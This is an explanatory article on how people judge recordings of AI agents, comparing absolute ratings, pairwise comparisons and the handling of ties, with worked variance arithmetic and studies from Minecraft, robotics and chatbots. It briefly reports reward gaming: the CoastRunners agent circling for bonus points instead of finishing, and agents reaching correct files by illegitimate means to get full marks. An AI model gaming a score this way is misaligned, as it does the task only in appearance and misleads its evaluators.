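# How people judge AI agent behaviour from recordings: absolute ratings, pairwise comparisons and ties

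## What raters watch and what they are asked

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as clicking through a website, playing a video game or moving a simulated robot. For many tasks, developers can measure how well an agent does with a second program that runs tests on a piece of code or reads the score at the end of a game. For tasks where nobody knows how to write such a program, people watch recordings of the agents and judge them one at a time or two side by side. Researchers use these judgements to rank agents, check automatic judges and train new agents.

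### Why people have to watch

*The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) describes, for example, a task in Minecraft, a video game in which players build things in a world made of blocks. The agent must create a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it. It starts in steep hills with two buckets of water and a snowball. Minecraft has no camera, so the moment the agent throws the snowball counts as the photograph. Raters judge whether there is a waterfall and how pleasing the picture is.

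A program could do part of this. The game keeps track of every block, so a short script could detect that the agent emptied a bucket on a slope and later threw the snowball. But there is no formula for a beautiful waterfall or a good camera angle, and a crude substitute, such as the amount of water in view, would favour an agent that floods the hillside. Shah and colleagues recall a well-known case of a substitute going wrong, in which an agent trained on the score of the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to circle forever collecting bonus items and never finished the race.

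Modern AI models can judge videos, but researchers still need people's verdicts to check whether the models' verdicts match them.

Recordings are also worth watching for some tasks that do have a test, because the test can misjudge the agent. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) studies web agents, which operate a browser on a user's behalf. In one example, a user wants to make an offer on a second-hand Google Pixel phone. If the test's author had one particular listing in mind, an agent that finds a different but equally valid listing fails. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes other problems with tests that check the final file produced by an agent on a desktop computer. An agent that went wrong at the first stage of a job scores zero, and so does one that got as far as the ninth. An agent that reached the right file by illegitimate means can get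 full marks.

### What counts as an episode

An *episode* is one recorded attempt by an agent at a task. Many papers call it a trajectory or a rollout. A *rater* is a person who watches episodes and answers set questions about them.

What raters see varies a good deal between studies. For the waterfall task, they watch a video of the whole attempt from the agent's point of view. Lù and colleagues gave their raters a sequence of screenshots with the agent's actions and written reasoning. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), raters saw only clips of one to two seconds, cut from longer runs of simulated robots and Atari games, and were told to judge only what happened in the clip. Wang and colleagues had people label every step of long computer sessions. In *Video2World* (2026), coding agents rebuilt the scene from a real video as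 an interactive world, and raters chose which of two reconstructions was more faithful to the original.

One reason to show raters recordings is that live sessions can be slow and expensive. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Team, 2022) describes this problem with live sessions between people and agents. Its alternative is to replay the start of a real human interaction, let the agent take over, record what the agent does and send the recording to raters. Recordings also let a second rater watch exactly what the first one watched.

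### One pair of episodes, two kinds of question

The running example is an invented pair of waterfall episodes that start from the same spot. In the left episode, the agent climbs to a ledge and empties a bucket, and water pours down the cliff. The agent then wanders off and throws its snowball while facing bare rock. In the right episode, the agent never touches its buckets. It walks straight to a waterfall that was already there, centres it in view and throws the snowball.

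An *absolute rating* judges one episode on its own. It can be a yes or a no. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the form that raters filled in for the 2022 competition, which has two yes-or-no questions: whether the player created a waterfall, and whether the video ends with the player looking at a waterfall that a player built. The left episode gets a yes and a no, and the right episode gets two noes. An absolute rating can also be a score. On a scale from 1 to 5, a rater might give the left episode a 3, because it has a real waterfall but no photograph of it, and the right episode a 2.

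A *pairwise comparison* is a judgement of which of two episodes is better, either overall or in one respect, called a *dimension*. The waterfall form covers four dimensions: efficiency of movement, choice of location, quality of the picture, and how human-like the player seemed. The rater then answers the overall question and has to justify that answer in writing. *MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2023), a framework for testing Minecraft agents on thousands of tasks, uses six dimensions that fit almost any task, including task progress, efficiency, creativity and the agent's recognition of its own errors.

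In the example, the right agent probably wins on movement. The left agent wins on location, since only it chose one. The overall winner is less obvious. Most raters would presumably choose the left agent, because the task was to make a waterfall and it made one. But the task description gives no relative weights for the waterfall and the photograph, so a rater who cares mainly about the picture could defend choosing the right agent.

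Showing two videos side by side produces a comparison only if raters are asked to compare them. The waterfall form shows both episodes at once, but its first two questions concern each player separately and so collect absolute ratings.

Absolute ratings and pairwise comparisons also carry different information. Scores of 3 and 2 imply that the left episode is better, and Zheng and colleagues derive their automatic judge's comparisons this way, by scoring each video and seeing which score is higher. Scores cannot be recovered from a comparison, because "left is better" could describe two excellent waterfalls or two failures, one slightly worse than the other. Milani and colleagues quote a rater who compared two waterfall videos. The left-hand player had not managed to climb the mountain, and the rater preferred the right-hand player while remarking that this player "didn't finish the tasks"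 either.

### The answers a comparison form may offer

A rater who compares two episodes needs a set of permitted answers. Across different forms the following ones occur.

| Answer | What a rater who gives it asserts | A waterfall pair that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Left, or right | The episode on that side is better in the respect in question. | Only the left agent builds a waterfall. |
| Tie (or draw) | Neither episode is better than the other. | Both agents build similar waterfalls on similar cliffs. |
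| Both bad | Neither episode is acceptable, whichever is better. | Each agent produces a trickle that nobody would call a waterfall. |
| Neither did anything relevant | Neither agent did anything that bears on the question. | The question is about the location of the waterfall, and both agents stood still. |
| Not applicable | The question does not fit this pair. | The question is about recovery from mistakes, and neither agent made one. |
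| Cannot tell | The rater has no sound basis for an answer. | Night has fallen in the game and the screen is nearly black. |

A *decisive answer* names a winner. A form that allows only decisive answers imposes a *forced choice*. Few forms offer close to the full list of answers. Christiano and colleagues offered left, right, "tie" and "can't tell". The waterfall form offers left, draw, right and "N/A" for single dimensions, but omits "N/A" for the overall question. Zheng and colleagues let raters call a pair a tie or call both episodes bad, and on single dimensions raters could record that neither agent took a relevant action.

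Some of these answers look like near-synonyms, and a little notation shows that they are not. Let *q*<sub>L</sub> and *q*<sub>R</sub> be the quality that a rater sees in the left and the right episode, in whatever respect is at issue, and let *b* be the lowest quality that the rater would accept. Then:

- "left" means *q*<sub>L</sub> > *q*<sub>R</sub>;
- "tie" means that *q*<sub>L</sub> and *q*<sub>R</sub> are too close for the rater to name a winner;
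- "both bad" means *q*<sub>L</sub> < *b* and *q*<sub>R</sub> < *b*.

Two recordings can both be bad whether or not one is better than the other, so "both bad" can be true of the same pair as "left" or "tie". A rater who may tick only one box must then choose between two true answers, and different raters will choose differently unless the instructions specify which to prefer.

When a rater answers "neither did anything relevant" or "not applicable", there is no *q*<sub>L</sub> or *q*<sub>R</sub> to compare. The first answer means that the agents could have acted and did not, and the second that the question does not fit the episodes. "Cannot tell" describes only what the rater was able to see or understand, so the episodes may still differ a great deal. Christiano and colleagues illustrate how this differs from a tie in their instructions for rating agents that try to keep a simulated pendulum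 upright. They tell raters to expect many ties where the pendulum has fallen, since two fallen pendulums are equally bad, and many "can't tells" where it has swung off the side of the screen and could be doing anything.

### What the answers are for

The most familiar use of these judgements is to rank agents. Shah and colleagues planned to have raters watch two videos at a time and pick the winner of each "match", then compute a score for every agent from many such results, much as chess federations rate players. Absolute ratings can also produce a ranking. DeepMind's team has raters mark each episode as a success or a failure and ranks the agents by their share of successes.

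A second use is checking an automatic judge against people. An automatic judge is a program, now usually a large language model or a model that also takes in images, that examines an episode and returns a verdict. Lù and colleagues had experts label web-agent episodes for success, unwanted side effects and pointless repetition, then put the same questions to several models. Zheng and colleagues and Wang and colleagues also collected human judgements partly for this purpose. The procedure treats the human answer as correct, so if the rater was careless or read the question in an unusual way, the judge can be marked wrong for a sound verdict.

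The third use is training. A *reward model* learns from human judgements to score behaviour, so that an agent can train towards high scores. Christiano and colleagues built one from comparisons of short clips while training an agent to maximise the scores it predicted. Because raters' answers help to determine what the next agent does, a misreading of what they meant by "tie" can affect its behaviour.

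One set of answers may serve several of these purposes. Milani and colleagues released the judgements used to rank entrants in the 2022 competition, and suggest using them to train reward models and develop automatic judges. All of these uses rely on forms that the raters filled in once, with one set of permitted answers.

### Reliability and interpretability

The usefulness of such answers depends on two properties. *Reliability* is how consistently the same material gets the same answer, whether from different raters or from the same rater on different days. Researchers usually measure it by having two people rate the same episodes independently. In Wang and colleagues' study, for example, a reviewer labelled each session before seeing the first annotator's labels. Perfect reliability is unrealistic. Shah and colleagues accept that repeating their evaluation would not give exactly the same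 numbers, and require only that the results be similar and consistent.

*Interpretability* here means what a reader may conclude from an answer, not the more common sense in AI research, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. Even a fair overall verdict is weak in this respect. Shah and colleagues concede that it can be unclear why an agent got a low score, so they added questions about specific features. They expect these to reduce the problem but not remove it, since raters may also respond to features that no question covers.

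Data can be reliable and still support almost no conclusion. One question on the waterfall form is which player took the better picture, and raters must select "Draw" if neither player photographed a waterfall that a player had built. In the running example, the left agent photographed bare rock and the right agent photographed a natural waterfall, so every rater who follows the instruction will answer "Draw", and will do so again if asked next month. Raters will also agree on "Draw" when both agents build fine waterfalls and photograph them equally well. Someone who has only the answers cannot distinguish these two cases, and hiring more raters would not help, because they would all follow the same instruction.

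## Choosing between rating one episode and comparing two

To find out which of two agents is better, researchers can subtract one agent's average absolute rating from the other's or collect pairwise comparisons. Those who choose comparisons usually expect raters to agree more. Arithmetic partly supports this expectation, but the same arithmetic shows that the data can improve without raters comparing anything.

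### How a rater's leniency cancels out

Think of a score as the sum of three parts:

*score* = *q* + *l* + *e*

Here *q* is the episode's quality as raters would see it on average. The rater's leniency, *l*, is the same for every episode they score. It is positive for a generous rater and negative for a strict one. The noise, *e*, changes from one score to the next, for instance because the rater looked away during an important moment or hesitated between a 3 and a 4.

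Suppose that the left waterfall episode deserves a 3 and the right one a 2. If a rater who is strict by 0.8 points scores the left episode and one who is generous by 0.8 points scores the right, the scores are 2.2 and 2.8, so the worse episode gets the higher score even without any noise. If the generous rater scores both, the scores are 3.8 and 2.8, which are both too high but differ by the correct amount.

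Suppose that leniency has a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 0.8 points, and noise has one of 0.6. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the variance of a difference is the sum of the variances of everything that goes into it. If two raters score one episode each, the difference between their scores includes two leniencies and two lots of noise, so its variance is 2 × (0.8² + 0.6²) = 2.00 and its standard deviation is 1.41. If one rater scores both episodes, leniency cancels out and only the noise remains, which gives a variance of 2 × 0.6² = 0.72 and a standard deviation of 0.85. The number of judgements needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance, so using separate raters takes about 2.8 times as many judgements (2.00 / 0.72).

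The improvement came from having the same person score both episodes, even though that person was never asked which was better. A study that uses absolute ratings can therefore get this improvement by assigning both episodes in a pair to one rater.

A rater's leniency cancels only if it is constant. If a rater becomes stricter over the afternoon, this lowers the second score of a pair more than the first. Personal taste doesn't cancel either. A rater who cares mainly about the photograph will mark down the left waterfall episode however many others they score, and the formula counts this as part of *e*. In either format, the remedy for taste is to use more raters.

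### What a bare winner leaves out

A comparison also removes the effect of a rater's leniency, but it doesn't record how much better one episode is than the other. A rater who thinks the left episode is better by a tenth of a point and one who thinks it is better by two points both tick "left".

It is possible to work out what this costs. Let *δ* be the true gap in quality between the two episodes, and let *σ* = 0.85 be the standard deviation of the gap that raters perceive. If the noise follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, the probability that a rater answers "left" is Φ(*δ*/*σ*), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. It equals one half when there is no gap and approaches one as the gap grows. For small gaps, the probability rises by 1/(*σ*√(2π)) for each point of true difference. The share of "left" answers among *n* comparisons has a variance of about 1/(4*n*). To turn that share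 back into a gap in points, divide its variance by the square of the slope:

1/(4*n*) × 2π*σ*² = (π/2) × *σ*²/*n*

The average of *n* score differences has a variance of *σ*²/*n*. Recording only the winner of each comparison multiplies this variance by π/2 (about 1.57), which gives a statistical efficiency of 2/π (about 64%).

| What the raters provide for the same pair of episodes | Variance of the estimated gap, per pair of viewings | Pairs of viewings needed for a standard error of 0.1 points |
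|---|---|---|
| Two raters score one episode each | 2.00 | 200 |
| One rater watches both and names the winner | 1.13 | 113 |
| One rater watches both and scores each | 0.72 | 72 |

With these numbers, scoring by separate raters takes about 1.8 times as many viewings as comparing. In general, comparing takes fewer viewings when the standard deviation of raters' leniency is more than about three quarters of the standard deviation of the noise. If all raters were equally strict, comparing would take 57% more viewings than scoring.

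The table is about two particular recordings. Ranking the agents behind them adds another source of noise, because an agent does better in some episodes than in others. If this luck has a standard deviation of one point, the three variances become 4.00, 4.27 and 2.72, and comparisons now do slightly worse than separate raters. Comparisons therefore suit agents whose episodes are consistent, or pairs of episodes that start from the same situation and so share some of the luck.

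The efficiency of 64% also holds only for close contests. It falls to 44% when the gap is wide enough that 84% of raters name the same winner, and to 13% when 98% do. At that point the winner is clear, but the answers carry little information about the margin. Finer answers recover much of the loss. A five-step scale from "left is much better" to "right is much better" can keep up to 92% of the information in a small gap, provided that raters agree on what "much" means.

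If the noise is equal, a rater who names a winner provides less information than the same rater giving two scores. Viewing the episodes side by side might make people more precise, but testing this requires evidence from outside the model used for the table. For naming a winner to provide more information than two scores, side-by-side viewing would have to cut the noise by at least a fifth, from 0.85 to below 0.68.

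### Whether side-by-side viewing makes raters more precise

The most direct test comes from machine translation. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways for professional translators to judge translated passages of news. In the first, translators saw one translation and marked the type and severity of each error, from which the researchers calculated a score. In the second, they marked errors in the same way but saw two translations side by side. In the third, they marked no errors and said whether one translation was better or much better than the other, or the two were about the same.

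The same three translators judged each passage in all three formats, so any improvement in agreement from side-by-side viewing must come from something other than their leniency.

| Format | Agreement, Chinese to English | Agreement, English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Marking errors in one translation at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Marking errors in two side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Choosing the better of two | 0.24 | 0.24 |

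The figures are Krippendorff's alpha values for agreement on which of the two translations came out better, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was highest among translators who saw two translations but never had to choose between them. Choosing a winner improved agreement only slightly over separate scoring, and hardly at all for German.

Song and colleagues also found a likely reason, which is that translators marked errors less consistently when they saw one translation at a time. Two translations of one passage often contain the same mistake, and a consistent judge would mark it in both. Translators who worked on one Chinese–English translation at a time marked the same words in both versions only 27% of the time. When they saw the two versions side by side, they did so 68% of the time. For German the figure rose from 45% to 79%. Marking a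 shared mistake in only one version creates a false difference between the scores, which helps to explain why separate scoring produced ties in just 7% of passages and the other two formats in between 12% and 19%. The same could easily happen with agents. If two Minecraft players get stuck on the same fence, a rater who watches their videos an hour apart may mark down only one.

The study has weaknesses as evidence for this. The researchers collected the separate scores in 2023 and the rest in 2024, so time and practice may account for part of the change. They also dropped one unusual translator, which reduced the Chinese passages from 377 to 220. Translations are also easier to compare than videos, because a reader can look back and forth between two sentences, while someone watching two five-minute episodes must remember the first or divide their attention. The gain may well be smaller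 for long episodes.

*To Rate or Not To Rate* (Wolfert and Kucherenko, 2021) used videos of an animated figure that gestures while it speaks, which are closer to agent recordings. The gestures came from three machine-learning models that are now old, but the study was about how people judge gestures. One hundred people each saw ten pairs of videos in both formats, and half the people started with each format. In the comparison format, they chose the figure that moved in the more human-like way or called the two equal. In the rating format, they scored each video from 1 to 5, and had to score both videos of a pair before moving on.

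Averages over 12 raters had a reliability of 0.62 with scores and 0.77 with comparisons, where 1 means that a different set of raters would give the same averages. By the standard formula for the effect of adding raters, scores would need about 25 raters to match comparisons by 12. This difference overstates the benefit of comparing, because the reliability measure counts leniency as disagreement. A strict rater and a generous rater who see the same gap between two videos still lower the figure for scores. Every rater in this study scored both videos, so subtracting one of a rater's scores from the other would have removed the leniency, and probably some of the advantage of comparisons.

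Comparisons were also faster, taking 25 seconds a page against 31 for a page with two scores. Raters could play both videos at once in the comparison format but not in the rating format, so the page layout may explain the difference. Both formats showed a larger quality difference between the models that earlier work had found to be further apart. The two formats' rankings of individual videos agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.46. Raters did not clearly prefer either format.

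Neither study directly measures whether watching two episodes side by side reduces noise by a fifth, the reduction needed to make up for recording only the winner. The translation results suggest that it is better to show the rater both episodes together and ask for a score for each than to ask only which is better.

### When the best format depends on the agents

As well as reliability, researchers usually want a format that can show one agent is better with as few judgements as possible, and no format is always best at this. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) tried five ways of judging chatbots on three pairs of models. They expected one model in each pair to be better, so they counted a method as more sensitive the more often that model won.

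The favourite was always the same 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot. Its three opponents were the same model without a rule that forced longer replies, a much smaller model with the same training, and a model of the same size trained on Reddit posts but not further trained on dialogue. Workers scored or compared either individual replies or whole conversations. They chatted with a model for six turns, except when comparing whole conversations, when they read finished ones. The table shows how often the favourite won on the question of which partner people would prefer for a long conversation.

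| Opponent of the favourite | Comparing replies | Comparing conversations | Rating replies | Rating conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum reply length | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| Smaller model | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| No dialogue training | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

The fifth method, which compared conversations that each chatbot had held with itself, gave 82%, 55% and 66%.

Comparisons did far better when one model wrote longer replies than the other. Smith and colleagues suggest that workers notice length much more easily when two texts are side by side. This makes comparisons more sensitive, but a rater who sees two episodes together may also give weight to whatever differs most visibly, such as length or speed, even if it matters little for the task. If longer replies were not better, the 77% figure would reflect this bias.

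The model without dialogue training was easiest to spot when workers judged each reply, because in the middle of a conversation they noticed at once when an answer made no sense. However, the 93% is somewhat inflated. For judgements of single replies, the researchers counted a whole conversation as a win for the model that did better on most turns, which exaggerates a consistent lead. The favourite's share of individual replies was 82%, still more than the 70% from comparing whole conversations.

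Against the smaller model, ratings of whole conversations came out four or five points ahead of comparisons on all three questions workers answered, including how human and how interesting the chatbots seemed. Each model had only about 68 such ratings, so this lead could be due to chance. The researchers calculated win rates from ratings by sampling each model's ratings and checking which model scored higher. They apparently did not pair ratings by the same worker. If they didn't, differences in workers' leniency remained in the data, and ratings might have done better with pairing.

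For other agents too, the amount of behaviour a rater sees can matter as much as the form of the question. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one or two seconds, which are the nearest equivalent to judging single replies. Clips this short work well for spotting a robot that twitches senselessly, but a rater watching them would miss that an agent had forgotten its task if it performed every step competently.

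### Scores and preferences for the same robot trials

In one study of physical robots, the same people both rated and compared the same attempts. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) tested seven policies, the programs that control a robot, on identical robot arms at seven universities. A central server gave an evaluator two policies on request, without their names. The evaluator arranged some objects, wrote an instruction, such as to close a drawer, and ran the policies one after the other from closely matched starting positions. Evaluators could choose different tasks because only the two attempts within a pair had to be alike.

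The evaluator then gave each attempt a progress score from 0 to 100, named the policy they preferred and explained the choice in writing. They had no rule for choosing. The network collected 612 such pairs.

In 11% of pairs, the evaluator either preferred one policy despite equal scores or preferred the policy with the lower score. The written explanations describe differences that the scores missed. In one pair, both policies finished the task, but one succeeded on the first try while the other dropped the object and had to pick it up again. In another, both put a cup on the table, after which one arm returned to its starting position and the other kept grabbing the cup. Such attempts deserve the same progress score, because progress measures how far the robot got, while the preference also reflects how it got there.

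Atreya and colleagues then asked which kind of answer gives the better ranking. To build a reference ranking, which they call an "oracle", they had the evaluator also run the other five policies on the same task after each pair and score them. They then ranked the policies by average progress score across all 4,284 attempts. Rankings from the preferences alone came much closer to this reference than the ranking from a conventional test with a fixed set of 17 tasks and 44 attempts per policy. A ranking model that used the preferences and accounted for task difficulty matched the reference most closely. Ranking the policies by their average progress scores within the original pairs also worked well.

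These results show that preferences can recover the ranking that a much larger set of scores would give. They cannot settle whether preferences or scores are the better measure, because the oracle consists of scores. If an evaluator rightly prefers the smoother of two successful attempts, that adds information missing from the oracle and may be counted as error. The test also favours the progress scores because the 1,224 scores from the original pairs make up two sevenths of the oracle, so the ranking based on them is partly compared with itself. The preferences did well despite these disadvantages. A neutral test would need an independent reference, such as the choices of people who had used each robot for a month.

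Zheng and colleagues also collected both ratings and comparisons, in Minecraft, but for a different purpose. Twenty expert players each spent an hour judging videos of people and agents attempting 60 tasks. The number of episodes is 500 in the main text, but ten per task in an appendix, which would make 600. For absolute ratings, a player watched one randomly chosen video and scored it on the study's six dimensions, which produced 227 ratings on about 50 tasks. For comparisons, a player watched two random attempts at the same task, by two agents, two people or one of each. After removing ties and pairs in which both attempts were bad, the researchers had 236 pairs with a winner.

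They checked an automatic judge against each set but did not check the two sets against each other. The judge's scores correlated most strongly with people's for task progress (0.78) and least for creativity (0.63). On comparisons the order was reversed, with an F1 score (a measure of correct classification) of 100, the maximum, for creativity and only 84 for progress. Creativity may be easier to compare than to score, but these results don't establish that, because the comparisons excluded the hard cases, where players could not name a winner, and the scores were not filtered in this way.

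### What only absolute ratings can show

The winner of a comparison may still have failed, and Wolfert and Kucherenko warn against treating even a wide margin as a sign of high quality. This warning matters even for current robotic systems. For *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 5,699 paired trials with four kinds of robot at 124 sites between 17 September and 28 October 2026. As in *RoboArena*, evaluators made up tasks, ran two anonymous systems under the same conditions, and recorded a preference and progress scores. They could also call a tie.

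Five of the eight systems were models built specifically to control robots. The best of these, MolmoAct2, led the other four in all six categories of task. Its expected score against an average opponent, counting a tie as half a win, was between 58% and 77%, but it completed only 6% to 13% of its tasks. Nguyen and colleagues calculated the expected scores by comparing how much progress the systems made. Scores based on the evaluators' preferences would also not have shown how few tasks the model completed. Someone choosing a model for a warehouse robot could use the expected scores to decide which one to try, but would need the completion rates to see that none of them is ready.

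The gap is widest on hard tasks. Systems completed 30.7% of the tasks that evaluators had rated 1 to 4 for difficulty on a ten-point scale, and 0.4% of those rated 9 or 10. Nearly every comparison on the hardest tasks was therefore between two failures. The main ranking in *RoboColosseum* uses successes and failures, so it treats two successes as evidence that a task is easy and two failures as evidence that it is hard.

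Absolute ratings can be too coarse as well. In a separate part of the study, a humanoid robot attempted five tasks using policies that had each learned from 100 demonstrations per task. No policy completed any of the tasks, so a yes-or-no question about success could not separate them, even though their average progress ranged from 13.3% to 23.2%. Progress scores can also fail to separate models. In 901 trials that paired a general AI model with a specialised robot model, the two made equal progress 242 times. Wolfert and Kucherenko reviewed earlier work on questionnaires and report that scales with four or fewer steps often lose precision and that more than six steps generally add nothing.

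Absolute rating also has the advantage of needing only one attempt by one agent, so the number of ratings grows in proportion to the number of episodes. The number of possible pairings grows much faster, as *n*(*n* − 1)/2 for *n* agents, so seven agents make 21 pairs and twenty make 190. Song and colleagues found it impractical to compare all their translation systems and chose five pairs for each language. In the chatbot study, rating took 4.39 hours of work per model for all three questions, or about 18 hours for four models. Comparing replies took 5.73 hours per pair for each question, or about 52 hours for all three questions on three of the six possible pairs, although it produced many more judgements than rating whole conversations did.

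Ranking agents by pairwise comparison can take fewer comparisons than it might seem, because not every pair has to be compared many times. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, those results are also evidence about how A compares with C. With seven policies, Atreya and colleagues obtained good rankings from about 100 comparisons, an average of fewer than five for each possible pair.

Raters can produce many comparisons with less effort by scoring several agents in a row. Seven scores from one evaluator on one task imply 21 differences, and the evaluator's leniency doesn't affect any of them as long as their standard stays the same. The *RoboArena* oracle uses this design. It is harder to arrange for long videos, where seven episodes could fill a working day.

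Absolute ratings also let a team compare a new agent with earlier ones without watching the old episodes again, provided the raters' standard has not shifted. Smith and colleagues found that their chatbot ratings depended heavily on the day of collection, so they collected ratings for all four models at the same time. A team that relies on old scores should therefore have its new raters rescore some of the old episodes. This takes much of the work that pairwise comparisons would have required, since raters would also have had to watch old episodes to compare the new agent with an earlier one.

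### Asking for both

When a rater is going to watch two episodes anyway, the sensible default is to ask for a score for each and then ask which was better. Most of the effort goes into watching the episodes and, above all, running the robot trials, so an extra question adds little. The scores show whether either episode was acceptable and how large the gap was, while the preference can separate two episodes with the same score. *RoboArena* and *RoboColosseum* both collect scores and preferences.

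When a rater scores two episodes and then compares them, the comparison will not be independent of the scores. A rater who has just given a 3 and a 2 may feel obliged to prefer the episode they scored 3. Smith and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own form, which asked for ratings of single replies and of the whole conversation on the same page. Researchers who want to know how well one format predicts the other should give the formats to different raters or leave time between them.

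Disagreements between the two answers are worth keeping. Equal scores with a clear preference usually mean the scale was too coarse or left something out. A preference for the lower-scoring episode could be a slip, or the rater may have applied a different standard to each question. The 11% in *RoboArena* includes both kinds, and the evaluators' written reasons make it possible to tell them apart.

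If episodes last an hour and each rater has time for only one, the study has to use absolute ratings, and it needs more raters to average out differences in leniency. If each rater judges just a few short clips and nobody can describe what a 3 for creativity looks like, asking for a comparison is safer.

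## Deciding whether raters may declare a tie

When raters see no winner, a comparison form can either allow them to declare a tie or require them to choose. Ties can be hard to interpret, but requiring a choice makes raters report preferences they don't have. On balance, the evidence favours allowing ties, as long as researchers check how their raters use them.

### What a rater can mean by a tie

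People have at least five reasons for calling a pair of episodes a tie.

| Reason | A waterfall pair that fits | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The episodes are equal. | Both agents stand still at the starting point. | Nearly all careful raters call it a tie. |
| The rater sees no difference. | One waterfall is slightly wider, but few people would notice. | Over many raters, forced choices lean towards one side. |
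| The differences cancel out. | One agent builds a waterfall but photographs bare rock. The other takes a fine picture of a natural waterfall. | Separate questions about each dimension have different winners. |
| The rater cannot judge. | Night has fallen in both videos. | The form has a separate "cannot tell" answer. |
| The rater wants to move on. | The rater stops watching after a minute. | This rater's ties are unusually frequent or fast. |

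Hiring more raters helps when a real difference is too small for most people to notice, but not when the episodes are equal. When differences cancel out, the winner depends on how much weight each dimension has in the task, which the researchers have to decide.

Recent rating forms still put several reasons under one label. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators compared two language model answers and could choose A, B, "tie" or "both bad / cannot judge". The last label covered wrong answers, malformed answers and items that nobody could judge reliably, so its count mixes model failures with problems in the test material.

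Even raters who mean the same thing by a tie differ in how large a gap they need before they name a winner. Suppose again that the gap a rater perceives varies around the true gap with a standard deviation of 0.85 points. If two episodes are exactly equal, a rater who ignores perceived gaps under 0.2 points will declare a tie 19% of the time, and a rater who ignores gaps under 0.5 points will declare one 44% of the time. If the true gap is 0.5 points, the second rater will still declare a tie 38% of the time. A tie rate can thus depend more on the raters' thresholds than on the episodes.

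*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert judgements of aesthetic quality, found that individual raters' tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%. Raters who declared more ties agreed less with the group's ranking, and the study suggests that excessive ties hide real differences in quality. The lower agreement could also arise because raters who declare many ties leave fewer decisive answers from which to work out their own rankings, so those rankings would be noisier even if every tie were sincere.

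### Draws in a Minecraft competition

The waterfall task comes from BASALT, a competition for Minecraft agents that ran in 2021 and 2022. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2022 round. Agents in that round also had to find a cave, pen a pair of animals in a village and build a house in the village's style. The organisers ranked 17 competitors: agents from 13 teams, a baseline that imitated human play, an agent that acted at random and two human experts.

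The judges were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker got a random task and two videos that started from the same place in the same Minecraft world. For the overall verdict, they chose left, right or draw. The organisers picked the pairs that would most reduce uncertainty in the current ranking, which probably favoured evenly matched agents. After removing 417 poor answers, they had 3,049 left from 65 workers.

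| Task | Comparisons | Draws | Share of draws | Decisive answers | Negative written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | 722 | 201 | 27.8% | 521 | 14% |
| Make a waterfall | 682 | 210 | 30.8% | 472 | 17% |
| Pen animals | 914 | 404 | 44.2% | 510 | 32% |
| Build a house | 731 | 320 | 43.8% | 411 | 28% |
| All tasks | 3,049 | 1,135 | 37.2% | 1,914 | 23% |

The organisers called the draws uninformative and collected more answers for the pen and the house to make up for them. The pen then had about as many decisive answers as the cave, but the house still had the fewest. At $3.75 an answer, the draws cost about $4,300.

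Milani and colleagues took the higher draw rates on the pen and house tasks to mean that the agents' attempts were harder to tell apart. This is nearly true by definition, and it doesn't show whether the agents did equally well or both failed.

The workers' written reasons suggest that the draws reflected failure by both agents. In *BEDD*, the paper that released the answers, Milani and colleagues used a program to classify each reason as positive, neutral or negative. As the table shows, negative reasons were about twice as common for the pen and house tasks as for the others. One explanation they offer is that both agents had problems on the harder tasks. However, workers had to justify decisive answers as well as draws, and the program's labels don't distinguish criticism of one agent from criticism of both.

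The final scores are consistent with this. On the pen task, the two human experts scored about 2.5 and the best team's agent 0.28. On the house task, the experts scored about 2.3, one team reached 1.11 and no other team got above 0.04. With agents this far below human level, many pairs must have consisted of two poor attempts. The closeness of the teams' scores is weak evidence that their agents behaved alike, because the scoring system moves two agents' scores closer together after a draw.

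The 2021 round had a similar pattern. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the teams made little progress on the house-building task and that all their agents scored about the same. Two agents that never build a wall are hard to tell apart because both have failed, so the organisers' reading and the alternative can both be correct.

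Much of the difference in draw rates between tasks probably comes from draws in which both players failed. The released data allow a direct test of this for the pen task, because its form had six yes-or-no questions about each player, such as whether the pen was closed and whether it held two animals of the same kind. If workers answered no for both players in most of the draws, those draws were shared failures. The same test won't work for the house task, because its only yes-or-no question was whether the player had harmed the village.

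Milani and colleagues also report that 80% of answers were draws in 2021, when a small group of contractors did the judging. They note that the change of workers may explain the fall in 2022. But the agents had also improved, and the pool being judged in 2022 included human experts, who would seldom draw with a weak agent. The two figures therefore don't show which change caused the fall.

### Draws between chatbots

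The most detailed study of what draws mean, *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), concerns chatbots. It used three sets of comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and pick the better reply or declare a draw. The sets contained 106,000 comparisons of text models, 24,000 of models that search the web and 30,000 of models that accept images as well as text. In each set, between 30% and 40% of the comparisons were draws.

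Rating systems like the one used in chess treat a draw as evidence of equal strength, so the higher-rated model loses points and the lower-rated one gains them. Tang and colleagues replayed the comparisons in order, predicting each result from the ratings at that moment, and then repeated this without updating ratings after draws. Predictions improved in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and rating system, even though draws were still among the results to be predicted. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the improvement came specifically from skipping the updates after draws.

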